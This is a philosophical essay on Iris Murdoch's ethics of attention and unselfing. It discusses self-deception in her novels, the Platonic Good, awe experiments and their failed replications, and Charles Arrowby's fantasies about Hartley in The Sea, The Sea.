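A consoling story comes next, and Harriet has hers almost at once. She decides that Blaise no longer loves Emily, that he must have suffered terribly from having to lie, and that he needs his wife now more than ever. Parts of this could be true, but she has hardly any evidence for it, and it turns a humiliation into a task only she can perform. The story need not be cheerful. Murdoch listed resentment and despair among the self's consolations, and a husband who despairs of his marriage, for example, no longer has to find out what his wife wants.

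Harriet then notices selectively. She does not doubt that Blaise loves her, and she is tempted to call the nine years a "scrape". Her son and her friend Edgar try to show her that the situation is intolerable. Edgar tells her that by forgiving so vaguely she has made it impossible for Blaise to stop lying.

Eventually the picture becomes fixed and stops feeling like a story. "Obsession shrinks reality to a single pattern," Murdoch wrote in *The Fire and the Sun* (1977), her short book on Plato and art. Harriet's pattern is that somebody must need her love, and it survives when Blaise leaves her for Emily. She offers herself to her neighbour Monty, who is not interested, and then to Edgar. She then pins her hopes on Magnus, a patient she has never met and who does not exist.

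Philosophers have long found self-deception puzzling, because a person who hides the truth from herself apparently has to know it first. Sartre used this puzzle against Freud, arguing that a mental censor could not keep a thought out without recognising it. The problem is less serious for Murdoch's account, because Harriet only has to turn her attention to something slightly more comfortable at each stage. This can become a habit without her deciding on it, and she never needs to hold the truth in her mind and then hide it.

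### Why looking inward is a poor cure

Murdoch agreed with Freud that the distortion comes from inside us, but she did not accept his remedy of looking inward. It is the obvious remedy, and psychoanalysts recommend it, as did, in their way, the philosophers who prized sincerity.

One reason is that we don't see ourselves clearly. "Introspection reveals only the deep tissue of ambivalent motive," Murdoch wrote. If Harriet asked herself why she forgave Blaise, she might find love, pity, fear of being alone and some pride in her own courage. All of them are probably there, but inspecting them won't tell her which one moved her, and she would be inspecting them with the same mind that made up the story.

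The other reason depends on Murdoch's model of psychic energy. Someone who studies the fire is still facing it. Murdoch said that attachment to something outside the fantasy mechanism frees people, and that close scrutiny of the mechanism often just strengthens it. She did not think willpower would help either, because she counted will as part of the psyche's natural energy. A man who resolves to be less selfish is drawing on the same energy that made him selfish. "Good, not will, is transcendent," she wrote in a passage that The Marginalian (2022) quotes. Her alternative was unselfing, which means turning attention away from the self.

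Murdoch thought that the ego could comfort itself even with guilt, painful as it is, and that guilt and the idea of punishment could be its subtlest tools. We find ourselves interesting, she argued, so we find our motives interesting, including their unworthiness. Suppose a man has let a friend down badly and spends the evening going over what he did. He feels dreadful, and this seems to him a way of making amends. By midnight he has condemned himself and come to admire his own severity, but he still hasn't rung his friend. Murdoch used the term sado-masochism for this pattern, in which suffering closely imitates goodness while turning all attention back to the self.

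Murdoch gave this problem to John Ducane, the main character of *The Nice and the Good* (1968), who has tried since childhood to become a good man and imagines himself as a judge. Mole quotes the narrator's comment that imagining oneself good may be necessary for becoming good, but may also make improvement impossible, through complacency or something worse.

Bradley Pearson, the narrator of *The Black Prince* (1973), is even better at self-analysis. He is an unsuccessful writer of fifty-eight who falls in love with Julian, the young daughter of his friends. Bradley knows that people have distorted ideas of themselves. He writes that the knowledge we get by observing ourselves is too abstract, while our direct awareness of ourselves is too "intimate and swoony and dazed". Yet he lies to Julian about his age, and he hides his sister's suicide so that it won't interfere with their first night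 together. Katsafanas suspects that Bradley's theory is partly an excuse, because if only a moral genius could describe himself accurately, Bradley can hardly be blamed for failing.

### What the sun adds

Murdoch thought that a person sitting by the fire had yet to see the Good, which the sun represents. "It is real, it is out there, but very distant," she wrote of the sun, in a passage quoted in *In the Light of the Good*, an essay on her reading of Plato. She added that it gives energy as well as light, and that looking straight at it is extremely difficult and quite unlike looking at things in its light. The essay connects this with Moore's view that "good" has no definition. We can say that an act was good because it was generous, but we can't say what goodness is apart from such cases.

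Murdoch rejected the two easiest explanations of the word "good", that it means fitness for a purpose, as in a good knife, and that it is a very general term of praise. She also denied that the Good belongs to a second world above this one. Outside the cave, the freed prisoner sees the people and things he has been living among all along.

Murdoch's account of how people come to understand an art such as painting helps explain how they can use a standard that nobody can define or reach. Someone who studies pictures for years begins to see degrees of excellence that she used to miss, and becomes dissatisfied with work she once accepted. She has never seen a perfect painting and couldn't describe one, but her rankings aren't arbitrary, because a better critic can show her that she has overrated something. Gomes compares this to what Kant called a regulative ideal, one that guides a search without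 being given to us as an object. Murdoch said that such a standard cannot be "taped", meaning that nobody can measure it or write its rules in advance.

This helps M, who can compare two views she has held and judge that "spontaneous" is fairer to D than "undignified", even though she has no perfect view of D to check them against. Katsafanas agrees that people detect improvements by comparing views with each other rather than with a finished ideal.

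Murdoch also expected the Good to put different goods in order, so that a good man would know when politics matters more than his family and when it doesn't. She believed that people find more and more unity among the virtues as they reflect on them. Gomes observes that she was careful here. She wrote only that reflection "rightly tends" to unify the moral world, so people may move towards unity without ever reaching it.

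Some of her claims were much bolder. She argued that a traditional description of God, as a single, perfect, transcendent and necessarily real object of attention, applies in some sense to the Good. Her argument that the Good is necessarily real is two sentences long, and Broackes calls their difficulty "extraordinary—perhaps maddening". Gomes takes her to mean that anyone who admits that one view of a thing can be more accurate than another is already committed to an ideal that governs the comparison.

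Her readers disagree about how much this proves. Maria Antonaccio thinks that, for Murdoch, nobody could have moral consciousness without the Good. Broackes suggests comparing the Good with numbers, which some philosophers say must exist because we are entitled to make judgements about them. On more modest readings, people only need to believe in an ideal standard. Taliaferro and Evans (2026), in *Iris Murdoch and the Transcendent*, take the bolder side and describe a transcendent Good that can transform us and lead us to renounce our egocentric nature. Gomes doubts that her essay depends much on the necessary reality of the Good. Murdoch wanted to show how creatures with Freudian minds could become better, and he thinks she needed an account of our capacity to attend to do this.

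### Loving people in the light of the Good

On Mark Hopwood's reading, which Blum reports, people love particular individuals in the light of the Good and love the Good through particular individuals. This avoids the worry that, if the Good matters so much, the people M meets might seem to be only a means of reaching it.

In M's case, the first half means that she holds her picture of D to a standard that neither of them invented, not that she should hunt for D's good points. The second half means that M need not think about goodness at all, because her love of the Good on a given occasion consists in wanting to get D right. A mother-in-law who reconsidered D for the sake of her own moral progress would be attending to herself again, like the prisoners who mistake the fire for the sun.

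Hopwood does not think people who do this well must all reach the same view. In a passage that Katsafanas quotes, he says we should ask which of M's descriptions makes "a genuine attempt to go beyond the easy patterns of fantasy" and to engage with D as a real individual. Murdoch wrote that the reality revealed by just attention is a single object for everyone only in "some very remote and ideal sense".

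Katsafanas goes further and denies that there is any single best view. He argues that Bradley's rapturous view of Julian, which nobody else can share, is in one way better than the view of people who find her flighty and ordinary. He compares it to a parent's view of a newborn, which is better than that of a bystander who sees a slimy, howling infant. The comparison is appealing but doesn't fit Bradley very well, because Julian, unlike a newborn, has an opinion on the matter and tells him, "You don't seem to know me at all."

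A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still ask why Murdoch needed the Good. M never sees it, and she cannot use it to decide which picture of D is correct. An entomologist also works towards a complete understanding of beetles that she will never have, and she does so without appealing to anything like the Good, so perhaps it would be enough to tell M to look carefully.

"Look carefully" is not quite enough, because a swindler looks carefully at his victim. The man by the fire has also looked carefully at something real, and then stopped. To explain what went wrong in both cases, one has to add that people should look justly and keep looking after they find something that satisfies them. With these additions, "look carefully" covers most of what Murdoch used the Good for in M's case. It leaves out her bolder claims, that the Good is one thing and necessarily real, but M does not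 seem to need those to improve.

### Whether M has to know herself

Murdoch's distrust of introspection seems to clash with her best example. M looks again because she has admitted that she is jealous and snobbish. If she had never thought about herself, she would presumably still think D vulgar.

Mole shows that the difficulty is general. A virtuous person may sometimes have to hurt someone, but she would not do it brutally. Whether an act is brutal depends partly on the agent's state of mind, so a person who wants to act well apparently has to pay attention to her own state of mind. Mole imagines a husband who wonders whether to confess a minor past indiscretion. The husband realises that keeping quiet is a way of being untrustworthy, and decides to tell his wife. A better man might have thought only of her, but it is hard to see any harm in the husband thinking about what kind of person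 he is.

Mole also shows how easily one could attribute to Murdoch the bad argument that we ought to avoid looking at ourselves because we ought to see things accurately and seeing oneself accurately is difficult. From these premises it follows only that this part of the duty is difficult. A complete ban on looking at ourselves would need the further premise that trying to see through the self's deceptions makes them worse, which Mole thinks is very hard to establish. Introspection can't establish it, because anyone who believed it on that basis would have undermined her own evidence. Watching other people can't either, because we can't tell how deceived they would have been if they had never tried.

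Murdoch held a weaker form of the premise, that scrutiny "often" strengthens the mechanism. She offered little evidence for this psychological claim beyond her readers' experience. Ducane and Bradley are persuasive examples, but they are fictional characters and so provide little evidence of how real people's minds work.

Mole and Samantha Vice, who wrote for the same collection, try to solve the problem differently. According to Mole, Vice thinks a strong prohibition on attention to the inner life is implausible and that Murdoch's position does not warrant one. Perhaps self-concern is harmful only in some forms or in some circumstances. Mole keeps the prohibition but rejects the idea that morally important states of mind are private events. He thinks they involve the world. If so, M might discover her own unfairness by attending to D, for instance by remembering that a remark she had taken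 as insolent was friendly.

Mole supports his stricter reading by pointing out that Murdoch called the humble man the most likely to *become* good. This seems to rule out self-attention even for beginners, who might otherwise resemble tennis players who have to think about their ball toss until they master it. But other remarks of hers favour Vice. Murdoch said that a minute understanding of one's own machinery is usually a delusion, "except at a fairly simple level", and M's admissions are fairly simple. M notes her jealousy and allows for it when she looks at D, without tracing it back to her childhood. Murdoch also accepted that seeing the fire might help a prisoner to leave the cave.

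So Murdoch can consistently say that M needs a little self-knowledge but should not linger over it. But simple self-knowledge works best on faults everyone has heard of. Jealous mothers-in-law are a cliché, so M could easily suspect herself of being one. Harriet's need to be needed would have been much harder for her to recognize, because she would have called it love.

More sophisticated self-knowledge might not have saved Harriet either. Katsafanas identifies four things that Murdoch associates with seeing better: attention, unselfing, love and what he calls conceptual articulacy. A person gains conceptual articulacy by finding better concepts for her experience or by understanding the ones she has more deeply. He argues that a person can have all four and still go wrong. One of his examples is a woman who reads websites about "trad-wives" (women who embrace a traditional, submissive role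 in marriage). Thinking hard about what it is to be a wife makes her more attentive, loving and self-denying, yet she seems to see the world less well. His main example is Harriet, who observes her own feelings closely and thinks seriously about bravery and love when she learns of the affair.

Harriet is probably not as selfless as Katsafanas says. She believes that only she can help everyone and avert disaster, and Edgar tells her, "You are trying to spare yourself." Katsafanas could fairly reply, as he does about love, that this objection makes it true only by definition that selfless people see truly.

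Katsafanas is more clearly right about articulacy. Harriet tells herself that she must find "a way of thinking about it", and she is clever enough to find one she can bear, whereas a less articulate woman might have had to accept the facts.

### The virtuous peasant

Murdoch began "The Idea of Perfection" by complaining that philosophers had "theorized away" certain facts, one of which was that an unexamined life can be virtuous. "It must be possible to do justice to both Socrates and the virtuous peasant," she wrote in The Yale Review. Socrates had said that the unexamined life was not worth living, but the peasant is good without ever having examined his. In her cave essay, Murdoch suggested that the peasant may have got out of the cave without even noticing the fire.

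If such people exist, goodness does not require self-scrutiny. Murdoch did not describe one in detail, though the narrator of *The Nice and the Good* allows that simple, unreflective people "may achieve a thoughtless excellence". Blum dislikes the label, since people with little education can be as reflective as anyone. He also sees a tension in Murdoch's view. She usually presented goodness as the result of long struggle against the ego, but she followed Schopenhauer in marvelling at the rare person in whom "the anxious avaricious tentacles of the self" are missing. Blum accepts that the difference may be one of degree, because even the peasant must sometimes have a bad impulse to resist.

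Humility may connect the two pictures. Murdoch wrote that the humble man can see other things as they are because he sees himself as nothing. *Murdochian Humility* interprets her as saying that becoming humbler and seeing better are a single achievement. The peasant has managed this without setting out to, which may be an advantage, because people who work on their humility, as Ducane might, risk becoming proud of their progress.

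But the peasant has no obvious way of finding out that he is wrong, whereas M knew what jealousy was and could suspect herself of it. Suppose the peasant has grown up believing, as his whole village does, that the family at the end of the lane are thieves. He has no grudge against them and no particular reason to look again. He might discover his mistake if he happened to be asked to work beside them through a harvest.

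## A kestrel, a foreign language and a painting

The peasant who thinks his neighbours are thieves would probably not discover his mistake by examining himself. He needs something outside himself, such as a harvest spent working beside them. In the lecture that contains her reading of the cave, Murdoch gave several examples of things that draw people's attention away from themselves, and the best known is a kestrel.

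Murdoch imagines looking out of her window, anxious and resentful, brooding on some damage to her prestige and oblivious of her surroundings. Then she notices a hovering kestrel. "In a moment everything is altered," she writes, in a passage that The Marginalian's *An Occasion for Unselfing* (2019) reprints. The brooding self and its hurt vanity have disappeared, and "There is nothing now but kestrel." When she thinks about the damage again, it seems less important.

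Murdoch adapted the idea of unselfing from what Weil called decreation, as Blum notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Her own version is very ordinary. The woman at the window has made no resolution and has learned nothing new about herself or about whoever hurt her pride. Murdoch began with nature because it was the easiest place to start, but she did not think it the most important place for moral change. She expected people who keep pot plants or watch birds to be surprised that anyone connected these activities with virtue.

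She added that people can do this deliberately, attending to nature to clear their minds of selfish care. But she also said that a self-directed enjoyment of nature seemed forced to her, and that we more properly take a "self-forgetful pleasure" in the pointless, independent existence of animals and stones. These remarks are in tension, since someone who watches birds in order to feel better is partly watching herself. They are compatible if a person can choose to look at nature but can't make herself forget her own concerns. Similarly, someone with insomnia can go to bed and turn off the light, but he can't fall asleep by trying. If a person with a grievance walks to the reservoir and checks every few minutes whether the grievance has faded, it probably won't.

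The example also works partly because Murdoch chose a trivial grievance, damaged prestige, which really does matter less than it felt. Suppose instead that a man at the window is brooding because he hit his son that morning. A kestrel might make that seem less important too, and he would be worse off for it, because if he looks properly he should find that it matters more than he had wanted to admit. The bird can interrupt the brooding, but the person brooding still has to look at the matter again afterwards.

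### How one attachment displaces another

In "On 'God' and 'Good'", Murdoch asked whether there are techniques for redirecting people's naturally selfish energy so that they act rightly when they have to choose. Gomes highlights her answer, which relies on a picture of the soul as a developing "mechanism of attachments". On this picture, people are always attached to something, and they can rarely let go just by ordering themselves to.

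Her plainest example is falling out of love. Telling oneself to stop loving someone unsuitable does little good, and Murdoch thought the same of resentment, hatred and jealousy. She said that people who deliberately fall out of love do it by finding new objects of attention, which bring new energy, and that another attachment displaces a painful or bad one most quickly.

A man whose girlfriend has left him joins a choir because a friend nags him into it. For the first few weeks he thinks about her whenever he isn't singing. By spring he is annoyed with the basses and wants the concert to go well, and he realises that he hasn't looked at her photographs since Sunday. He never decided to stop loving her. He used his will only to get himself to rehearsals, and Murdoch gave the will roughly this modest role.

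Murdoch thought prayer works in the same way. In a passage Crawford quotes in *Iris Murdoch on Art, Attention and the Metaphysics of the Good*, she said that prayer is properly "simply an attention to God which is a form of love", rather than asking for things. Christians traditionally hold that God answers such attention with grace, help that people could not have given themselves. Murdoch thought believers fortunate, particularly those who conceive of God as a person, because they can fix their thoughts on something that gives them energy. They also have practices that make it easier to attend. An essay in UnHerd mentions lighting a candle, and Murdoch said that a sacrament gives an invisible act of the spirit a visible place.

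The jilted man has none of this. He has to find a new object of attention and may pick a bad one, whereas the believer thinks hers is perfect.

Crawford, who is a Christian, finds it dogmatic of Murdoch to borrow so much from religion while refusing to consider that God might exist and love us back. An atheist can ignore the charge of dogmatism, but the complaint also raises a difficulty about how attention works. Murdoch treated it as a psychological fact that people draw energy from God when they attend to him. If the energy comes from attention itself, anyone can get something similar from a person or a painting, but an unbeliever can't if it depends on believing that someone is listening. Her examples from art and nature suggest that attention alone supplies some of the energy, though we can't tell from them how much.

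Harriet Gavender illustrates a further problem, with displacement itself. After her husband left, she pinned her hopes on three other men in turn, one of them imaginary. Each attachment displaced the one before it, much as Murdoch said it would, but through all of them Harriet still saw herself as the woman whom somebody must need. A new attachment helps only if its object gets in the way of the fantasy, as the kestrel does for as long as it hovers.

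### Learning Russian

Learning a language draws attention away from the self for years. Plato had recommended mathematics as a training for the soul, and Murdoch took the example of someone learning Russian. The learner faces a structure that has authority over her and existed long before she took an interest in it. The work is hard, and she may never entirely finish it. An English speaker would like to have one verb for "go", but she has to accept that Russian uses different verbs for going on foot and going by vehicle.

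Murdoch thought that love of a foreign language leads the learner away from herself, towards something that her mind cannot take over or make unreal. Learning the language also requires honesty, because a student who pretends to know a word will soon be stuck. Murdoch saw this as preparation for the honesty of a scholar who is not even tempted to hide a fact that ruins his theory.

Seeing the kestrel involves nothing like this. The bird appears by luck and brings relief in a moment, while the student of Russian feels no relief on most evenings and has to keep going anyway. She also gets corrected, for example by a blank look when she asks for the station. M had no such way to check whether "spontaneous" was the right word.

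*Murdoch on Ethical Formation in a Changing World* describes moral learning, in Murdoch's view, as "complexly intertwined with other forms of learning". That is plausible, but it leaves open how much the humility gained from learning a language carries over to anything else. A man who learns Russian to interrogate prisoners has to be as honest about his mistakes as a woman who learns it to read Chekhov. He may become a patient and scrupulous student without becoming any kinder to the prisoners. Studying a language also differs from attending to a person, because a person can be harmed if the purpose is bad.

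### Dora at the National Gallery

Murdoch gave one of her characters an experience like the one with the kestrel. In *The Bell* (1958), which Gomes cites, Dora is an unhappy young wife who has run away to London from her husband and the religious community where he is staying. In the National Gallery she stops at a Gainsborough. The narrator describes it as something "which her consciousness could not wretchedly devour". Until then everything had seemed part of her dreary mood, but the pictures are real and outside her, and they are better than anything in that mood.

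Dora goes back to the community. She is not much wiser for the visit, since she soon plots to stage a false miracle with an old bell from the lake.

A painting can do what the kestrel did, and Murdoch thought both have a perfection of form that is hard to absorb into daydreams. But she thought art is easier to misuse. Most of it, she said, is consoling fantasy, in which artists project their own obsessions and wishes. Even in front of a great work, the viewer has a task like the artist's, which is to see as much reality in it as the artist managed to put there and not to "use it as magic". A lonely man who plays the same sad song all evening because it makes his loneliness feel grand is using it as magic, however good the song is.

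Art can add something that a kestrel or a foreign language cannot, because it is so often about people. In a passage that Crawford reproduces, Murdoch wrote that people learn from great art to look at real things and love them without trying to possess them. A great artist looks at his subjects with justice and mercy, even when they are absurd, repulsive or evil. Murdoch wanted art to show human life truthfully, including death and chance, which people usually avoid thinking about, in a form that they can bear to keep looking at.

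*King Lear* is a fair example. A vain old man misjudges all three daughters, and the one who loved him dies for no good reason. Most people would look away from this in their own families, or start working out who was to blame, but in the theatre they keep watching and feel sorry for nearly everybody. They learn what it would be like to see a foolish man clearly without despising him, which is close to what M was attempting with D.

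The safety of the theatre is also its weakness, because the audience can feel compassion for Lear without ever having to give him a place to stay. Murdoch seems to have known this, since she called the experience of art "a kind of goodness by proxy".

### People who love birds and are cruel

All this may seem far from morality, since a cruel person can love kestrels, speak beautiful Russian and weep at *King Lear*. Murdoch accepted in the same lecture that merit in one area does not seem to guarantee merit in another. A good artist may be unwise at home, she said, and a concentration camp guard can be a kindly father. But she added that the artist had at least made a start, and that the guard might, on closer inspection, have his limitations as a father.

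The remark about the guard is the weakest part of her answer. It might be true of many guards, whose love for their children could be possessive or sentimental. But she gave no reason to think it true of all of them, and her view would be hard to defend if it allowed no exceptions.

Her qualifications give her a better reply. A great artist, she wrote, is a good man "in respect of his work", which leaves open how he treats his wife. She conceded that even great art "cannot guarantee the quality of its consumer's consciousness". The Dorsey Post's *Magnetic and inexhaustible reality* includes her claim, which is only that our ability to act well when the time comes depends "partly, perhaps largely" on our habitual objects of attention. The cruel birdwatcher is a counterexample to the claim that watching birds makes people good, but not to the claim that it helps, because he might have been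 worse without it or have acquired an ability that he never uses on people. A man who can stand in a marsh for two hours waiting for a warbler knows how to wait quietly for something to show itself, but he may never have thought of doing this with his wife.

But this defence makes Murdoch's claim much harder to test, and she did not always keep to the weaker version. She also called the appreciation of beauty "a completely adequate entry into" the good life, and more than an analogy of it, because it checks selfishness in order to see what is real. That seems too strong. Birds never criticise the man in the marsh or need anything from him, and he may love them for that reason. If so, watching them mostly takes him away from the people who provoke his selfishness, rather than checking it.

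Murdoch's best answer to him is her remark elsewhere in the lecture that a scholar who is also a good man knows the proper place of his subject in his life as a whole. Someone who leaves his wife alone with a sick baby to go and see a rare wader may attend to the bird perfectly and still fail to see that his wife and baby needed his attention. Murdoch expected the Good to provide this ordering of different goods, which nobody can learn just by attending to the bird.

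The woman at the window may also be furious again by dinner. Murdoch never said that one kestrel would change anybody, and her talk of habitual objects of attention implies that change would take many such moments. But even a short interruption can teach the woman something she might not have learned by examining her motives all afternoon. She noticed that the injury shrank when she stopped thinking about it, so some of its size must have come from her brooding.

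### The softer view we take of people we love

Most people's strongest attachments are to other people, so it matters a lot how those attachments affect their judgement. If loving someone means seeing them as better than they are, then a person who escapes a grievance by loving somebody has only replaced one false view with another.

Julia Driver takes up this problem in *Love and Unselfing in Iris Murdoch* (2020). She accepts that, for Murdoch, love is a form of unselfing. But people in love often overlook or play down the faults of those they love. Driver argues that Murdoch's view can allow this when the flaws do not bear on who the person truly is. In her view, unselfing rules out selfish delusion but allows a softer view of the people we love.

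Her distinction fits many ordinary marriages. A wife knows that her husband tells the same story about a ferry at every dinner party, and she no longer holds it against him. She could describe the fault accurately, and her softness lies in how little weight she gives it. If she were as soft about his habit of shouting at waiters, most people would say she was protecting herself from something. Driver's view also explains Harriet's case well, since Harriet was very soft about her husband's nine years of lying and her softness spared her a humiliation.

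It is hard to decide which flaws belong to the true self. Somebody who loves a man has a motive for counting his generosity as part of it and his temper as separate, and somebody who resents him has the opposite motive. M could tell herself that D's noisiness was superficial and her cheerfulness went deep, but a year earlier she could have told herself the reverse. Asking whom the softness serves is probably more useful than asking what lies deepest, because the wife at the dinner party gains little from forgiving the ferry story. This is compatible with Wolf's view that the best love sees flaws clearly, as long as someone can see a flaw clearly without minding it.

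A reader who commented on Crawford's essay has a different complaint, which is about the word. She is never more fully herself, she writes, than when she is loving her husband, her children or her retriever, and there is nothing "unself" about it. She seems right about the experience. Murdoch could agree, because what she wanted to quieten was self-concern, and the woman's humour and long memory of her family presumably help her to see them. (The philosopher Sabina Lovibond has raised the more political worry that such an ideal suits people whom others have already taught to efface themselves.)

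### Experiments on awe

Murdoch relied on her readers to recognise the experience of seeing the kestrel, and she had no other evidence for its effect. Psychologists have since tested a related claim, that awe makes people feel smaller and treat others better. In *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior*, Piff, Dietze and colleagues (2015) reported five studies with 2,078 participants in total.

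Most of those people (1,519) took part in a national survey. Those who tended to feel awe were more generous in an economic game, even after the researchers allowed for other kindly emotions such as compassion. That is only a correlation, so the other four studies were experiments. In one, 75 people wrote about a time they had felt awe, a time they had felt pride, or a neutral event, and the awe group then made more ethical decisions. Two more used videos, including some of grand or threatening natural scenes. Awe increased generosity in one and concern for other people's welfare in the other.

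The last experiment most closely resembles Murdoch's kestrel example. Participants stood in a grove of very tall eucalyptus trees and looked up, for one minute according to Medical Xpress (2015), while others looked at a large building. A researcher then dropped a box of pens, as if by accident, and the people who had looked at the trees were more helpful. "People felt smaller and less self-important," Piff said in UCI News' *Awe promotes altruistic behavior, UCI-led study finds*. The researchers calculated that this feeling of a "small self" explained only part of the effect on behaviour.

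These results, which seem to support Murdoch, have not held up well. In *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026) showed 625 people online a film of Yosemite, a film of funny animals or an old interview about architecture. Those who watched the Yosemite film averaged 4.03 on a seven-point scale of self-diminishment, against 2.55 for the funny animals and 2.68 for the interview. But the three groups scored almost the same on a five-point scale of helpfulness (3.24, 3.24 and 3.21). When 570 other people wrote about awe, happiness or their morning routine, the helpfulness scores were again almost identical.

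Those two failures are less damaging than their sample sizes suggest. The helpfulness scale asks people what they are generally like, such as whether they help best when others are watching, and we shouldn't expect four minutes of Yosemite to change that. So the team also used the pens to measure helpfulness, this time with 91 students in virtual reality. Some rose slowly above the building they were sitting in until they could see the whole Earth. They felt more awe than students who sat in a dull virtual living room, but they were no more helpful. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the difference in self-diminishment was too small to be statistically reliable.

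The hardest result to explain away came in 2025, when Graziosi and colleagues repeated the original writing experiment as closely as they could. They used the first team's materials and nearly 190 people, about two and a half times as many as before. Writing about awe made people feel smaller, as in 2015, but did not change their ethical decisions. The team did not repeat the eucalyptus grove experiment, so that finding has not been retested in its original form. For now it seems that psychologists can make people feel smaller fairly easily, but that this does not reliably improve their behaviour.

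Even where awe and kindness do go together, the sense of a small self may not explain why. *Dispositional Awe Positively Predicts Prosocial Tendencies* found that feelings of connectedness and empathy partly explained the link, but the sense of a small self did not. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* supports the small-self explanation, but cites earlier evidence that threatening kinds of awe can make people with low self-esteem less helpful.

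Murdoch could reasonably say that none of this is quite what she meant. Psychologists define awe partly by vastness, and a kestrel is small. More importantly, a person who reports feeling small and insignificant is reporting something about herself, while the woman at the window is not thinking about her own size at all. *The effects of awe on interpersonal forgiveness* separates two parts of the small self, self-size and self-focus, and only a drop in self-focus resembles unselfing. That drop is hard to measure, because asking people whether they have stopped thinking about themselves makes them think about themselves again.

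We can learn even less from the experiments about lasting moral change. The researchers measured behaviour, mostly towards strangers, shortly after a brief experience, whereas Murdoch was writing about what people attend to over years and whether they come to see particular individuals more justly. For a proper test, researchers would recruit people who each had a grudge against someone they knew, and give half of them a year of birdwatching or Russian lessons. At the end, someone who knew both people would judge whether the participant's account of the other had become fairer. Even if the birdwatchers' accounts had become fairer, the cause might be the time spent out of the house rather than the attention to birds.

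## Two characters from the novels: Charles Arrowby and Julius King

A novelist can follow one person's view of another at length, as Murdoch does in *The Sea, The Sea* (1978). Its narrator, Charles Arrowby, is a famous theatre director in his sixties who has retired to a damp house by the sea, he says, to "learn to be good". He discovers that Hartley, whom he wanted to marry more than forty years earlier, lives nearby with her husband, Ben Fitch, and he decides to rescue her.

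### Charles's evidence

Charles has some reason to think Hartley is unhappy. He listens outside the Fitches' house and hears them quarrel, and he knows their adopted son, Titus, has fallen out with them. In his introduction to the novel, John Burnside calls Ben, a former soldier, brutish. Readers know Ben only through Charles, who is jealous of him, but the marriage may well be bad.

Charles, though, needs Ben to be a bad husband and Hartley to want to leave Ben for him. The quarrel supports the claim about Ben but is no evidence of whom Hartley loves. Yet every sign of misery in their house makes Charles more certain that Hartley loves him.

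He had reasoned this way since he was young. Hartley told him on a canal towpath that she couldn't marry him because they wouldn't make each other happy, and he would go away and be unfaithful. Charles writes this down and then asks, "did the words conceal other words which she dared not say?" When she disappeared, he put a notice in the local paper and wrote dozens of letters. Her mother replied that Hartley had married, and he decided that her parents were liars. An acquaintance eventually told him, "You must simply accept that she does not want you." Charles believed him about the marriage but never quite accepted that Hartley did not want him.

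Charles has since had a string of affairs and broken up at least one marriage, which is roughly what Hartley feared. He blames her for it, saying he would have been faithful if she had stayed, so he doesn't see even his infidelities as evidence that she judged him well.

When he meets her again, she is frightened and wants him to leave her alone, and he puts this down to fear of Ben. He uses Titus to lure her to his house, sends the car away, and writes a provocative message to Ben before she realises that she can't leave. He shuts her in an inner room with no outside window. When she protests, he decides that she is "locked up inside her own nightmare", though he has locked her up himself. Eventually she screams in front of his house guests and he takes her home, still expecting to win her back.

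Titus later drowns in a dangerous stretch of sea where Charles had encouraged him to swim. The Fitches then tell Charles over tea that they are moving to Australia. According to EBSCO, Charles keeps his fantasy of a reunion until he is snooping around their house and a neighbour shows him a happy postcard from Hartley.

### What the reader can see

Murdoch has Charles report enough for the reader to correct him without her interrupting. Before he knows that Hartley is nearby, he mentions that he sometimes sees traces of her in other women. He has just seen one in an old woman in the village, a look of Hartley's "placed like a mask upon somebody entirely different". The old woman was presumably Hartley herself, and he had taken her for a stranger who looked a little like the girl he remembered.

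Charles also makes smaller slips. He asks himself whether he would have been faithful to Hartley, and answers that he must have been if she had "sewed for me, cooked for me". He imagines her gnawed by regret and admits that this pleased him. After several pages of anguish, he notes that he ate three oranges at eleven o'clock.

Charles observes some things well. He notices a colony of tiny crabs in a rock pool, "like little transparent yellow grapes", and writes, "I think I am becoming more observant." That is true of how he looks at the crabs. Like the birdwatcher in the marsh, he can give his full attention to an animal that asks nothing of him, but this doesn't help Hartley.

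By the end Charles understands a fair amount. SuperSummary quotes his admission that he had been "reading my own dream text and not looking at the reality". Katherine Weese and Bran Nicol, who have both written about the novel's form, think he makes real moral progress. Burnside points out that in the last pages Charles is contemplating a return to the theatre and to his old love affairs. His admission seems sincere, but he makes it when Hartley is out of reach and he has nothing to give up by making it. It is also mostly about himself. He has learned that his picture of Hartley was made up, but he still has very little idea who she is.

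### Fantasy and imagination

Charles missed more than forty years of Hartley's life and has to picture them somehow, so Murdoch would not have told him to stop imagining. She thought that people always picture a situation before they reason about it, and that this picture already contains a judgement. She distinguished fantasy, which serves the ego, from imagination, which is an attempt to see what is really there. Gallego-Ortiz (2026), in *Iris Murdoch's Concept of Imagination and Its Role in Moral Life*, traces the distinction to her reading of Plato and Kant.

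Fantasy corresponds to what Plato called *eikasia*, the lowest state of mind in the *Republic*, in which people mistake images for the things themselves, as the prisoners watching shadows in the cave do. Gallego-Ortiz compares its effect to that of an anaesthetic, because people who are comfortable with an image don't ask where it came from. Murdoch added that we pull real people into our fantasies, "making them into dream objects of our own".

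This fits Charles, although he knows that most of his images are images. He compares himself to Prospero, the magician in *The Tempest*, and Hartley to Dante's Beatrice. Titian's painting of Perseus saving Andromeda from a sea monster inspires his rescue plan. He calls some of his speculations pompous nonsense. The only image he can't recognise as one is the girl he believes is still there inside the elderly woman.

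Murdoch turned to Plato's *Timaeus* for an example of good imagination. In it, a craftsman-god called the Demiurge makes the world by looking at a perfect model. He is working in a different material, so he can't copy the model exactly and has to interpret it. He looks at it with love and makes the best image he can. When someone thinks about another person, that person is the model, and no set of thoughts can duplicate them. Charles reverses this. His model is a picture he formed in his teens, and he treats the living woman as material to shape until she resembles it.

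Murdoch took from Kant the idea that imagination is free. Kant thought that everyday imagination, mostly outside our control, assembles what we sense so that we can apply concepts to it. He thought imagination is freer in art and the enjoyment of beauty, and that an artist of genius can use it to create "a second nature", an order nobody had seen before. Kant kept this creative power separate from morality, where he wanted people to discern universal principles. Murdoch thought we use it in moral life too, because M can't learn from a principle what this particular daughter-in-law is like.

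Charles makes Kant's caution look sensible. He is a gifted director who has begun to treat his neighbours as if they were his actors, and Hartley needs protection from his creativity. Murdoch can reply that only half of her account comes from Kant. The other half comes from Plato's Demiurge, who also creates, but does so while looking at something he did not invent.

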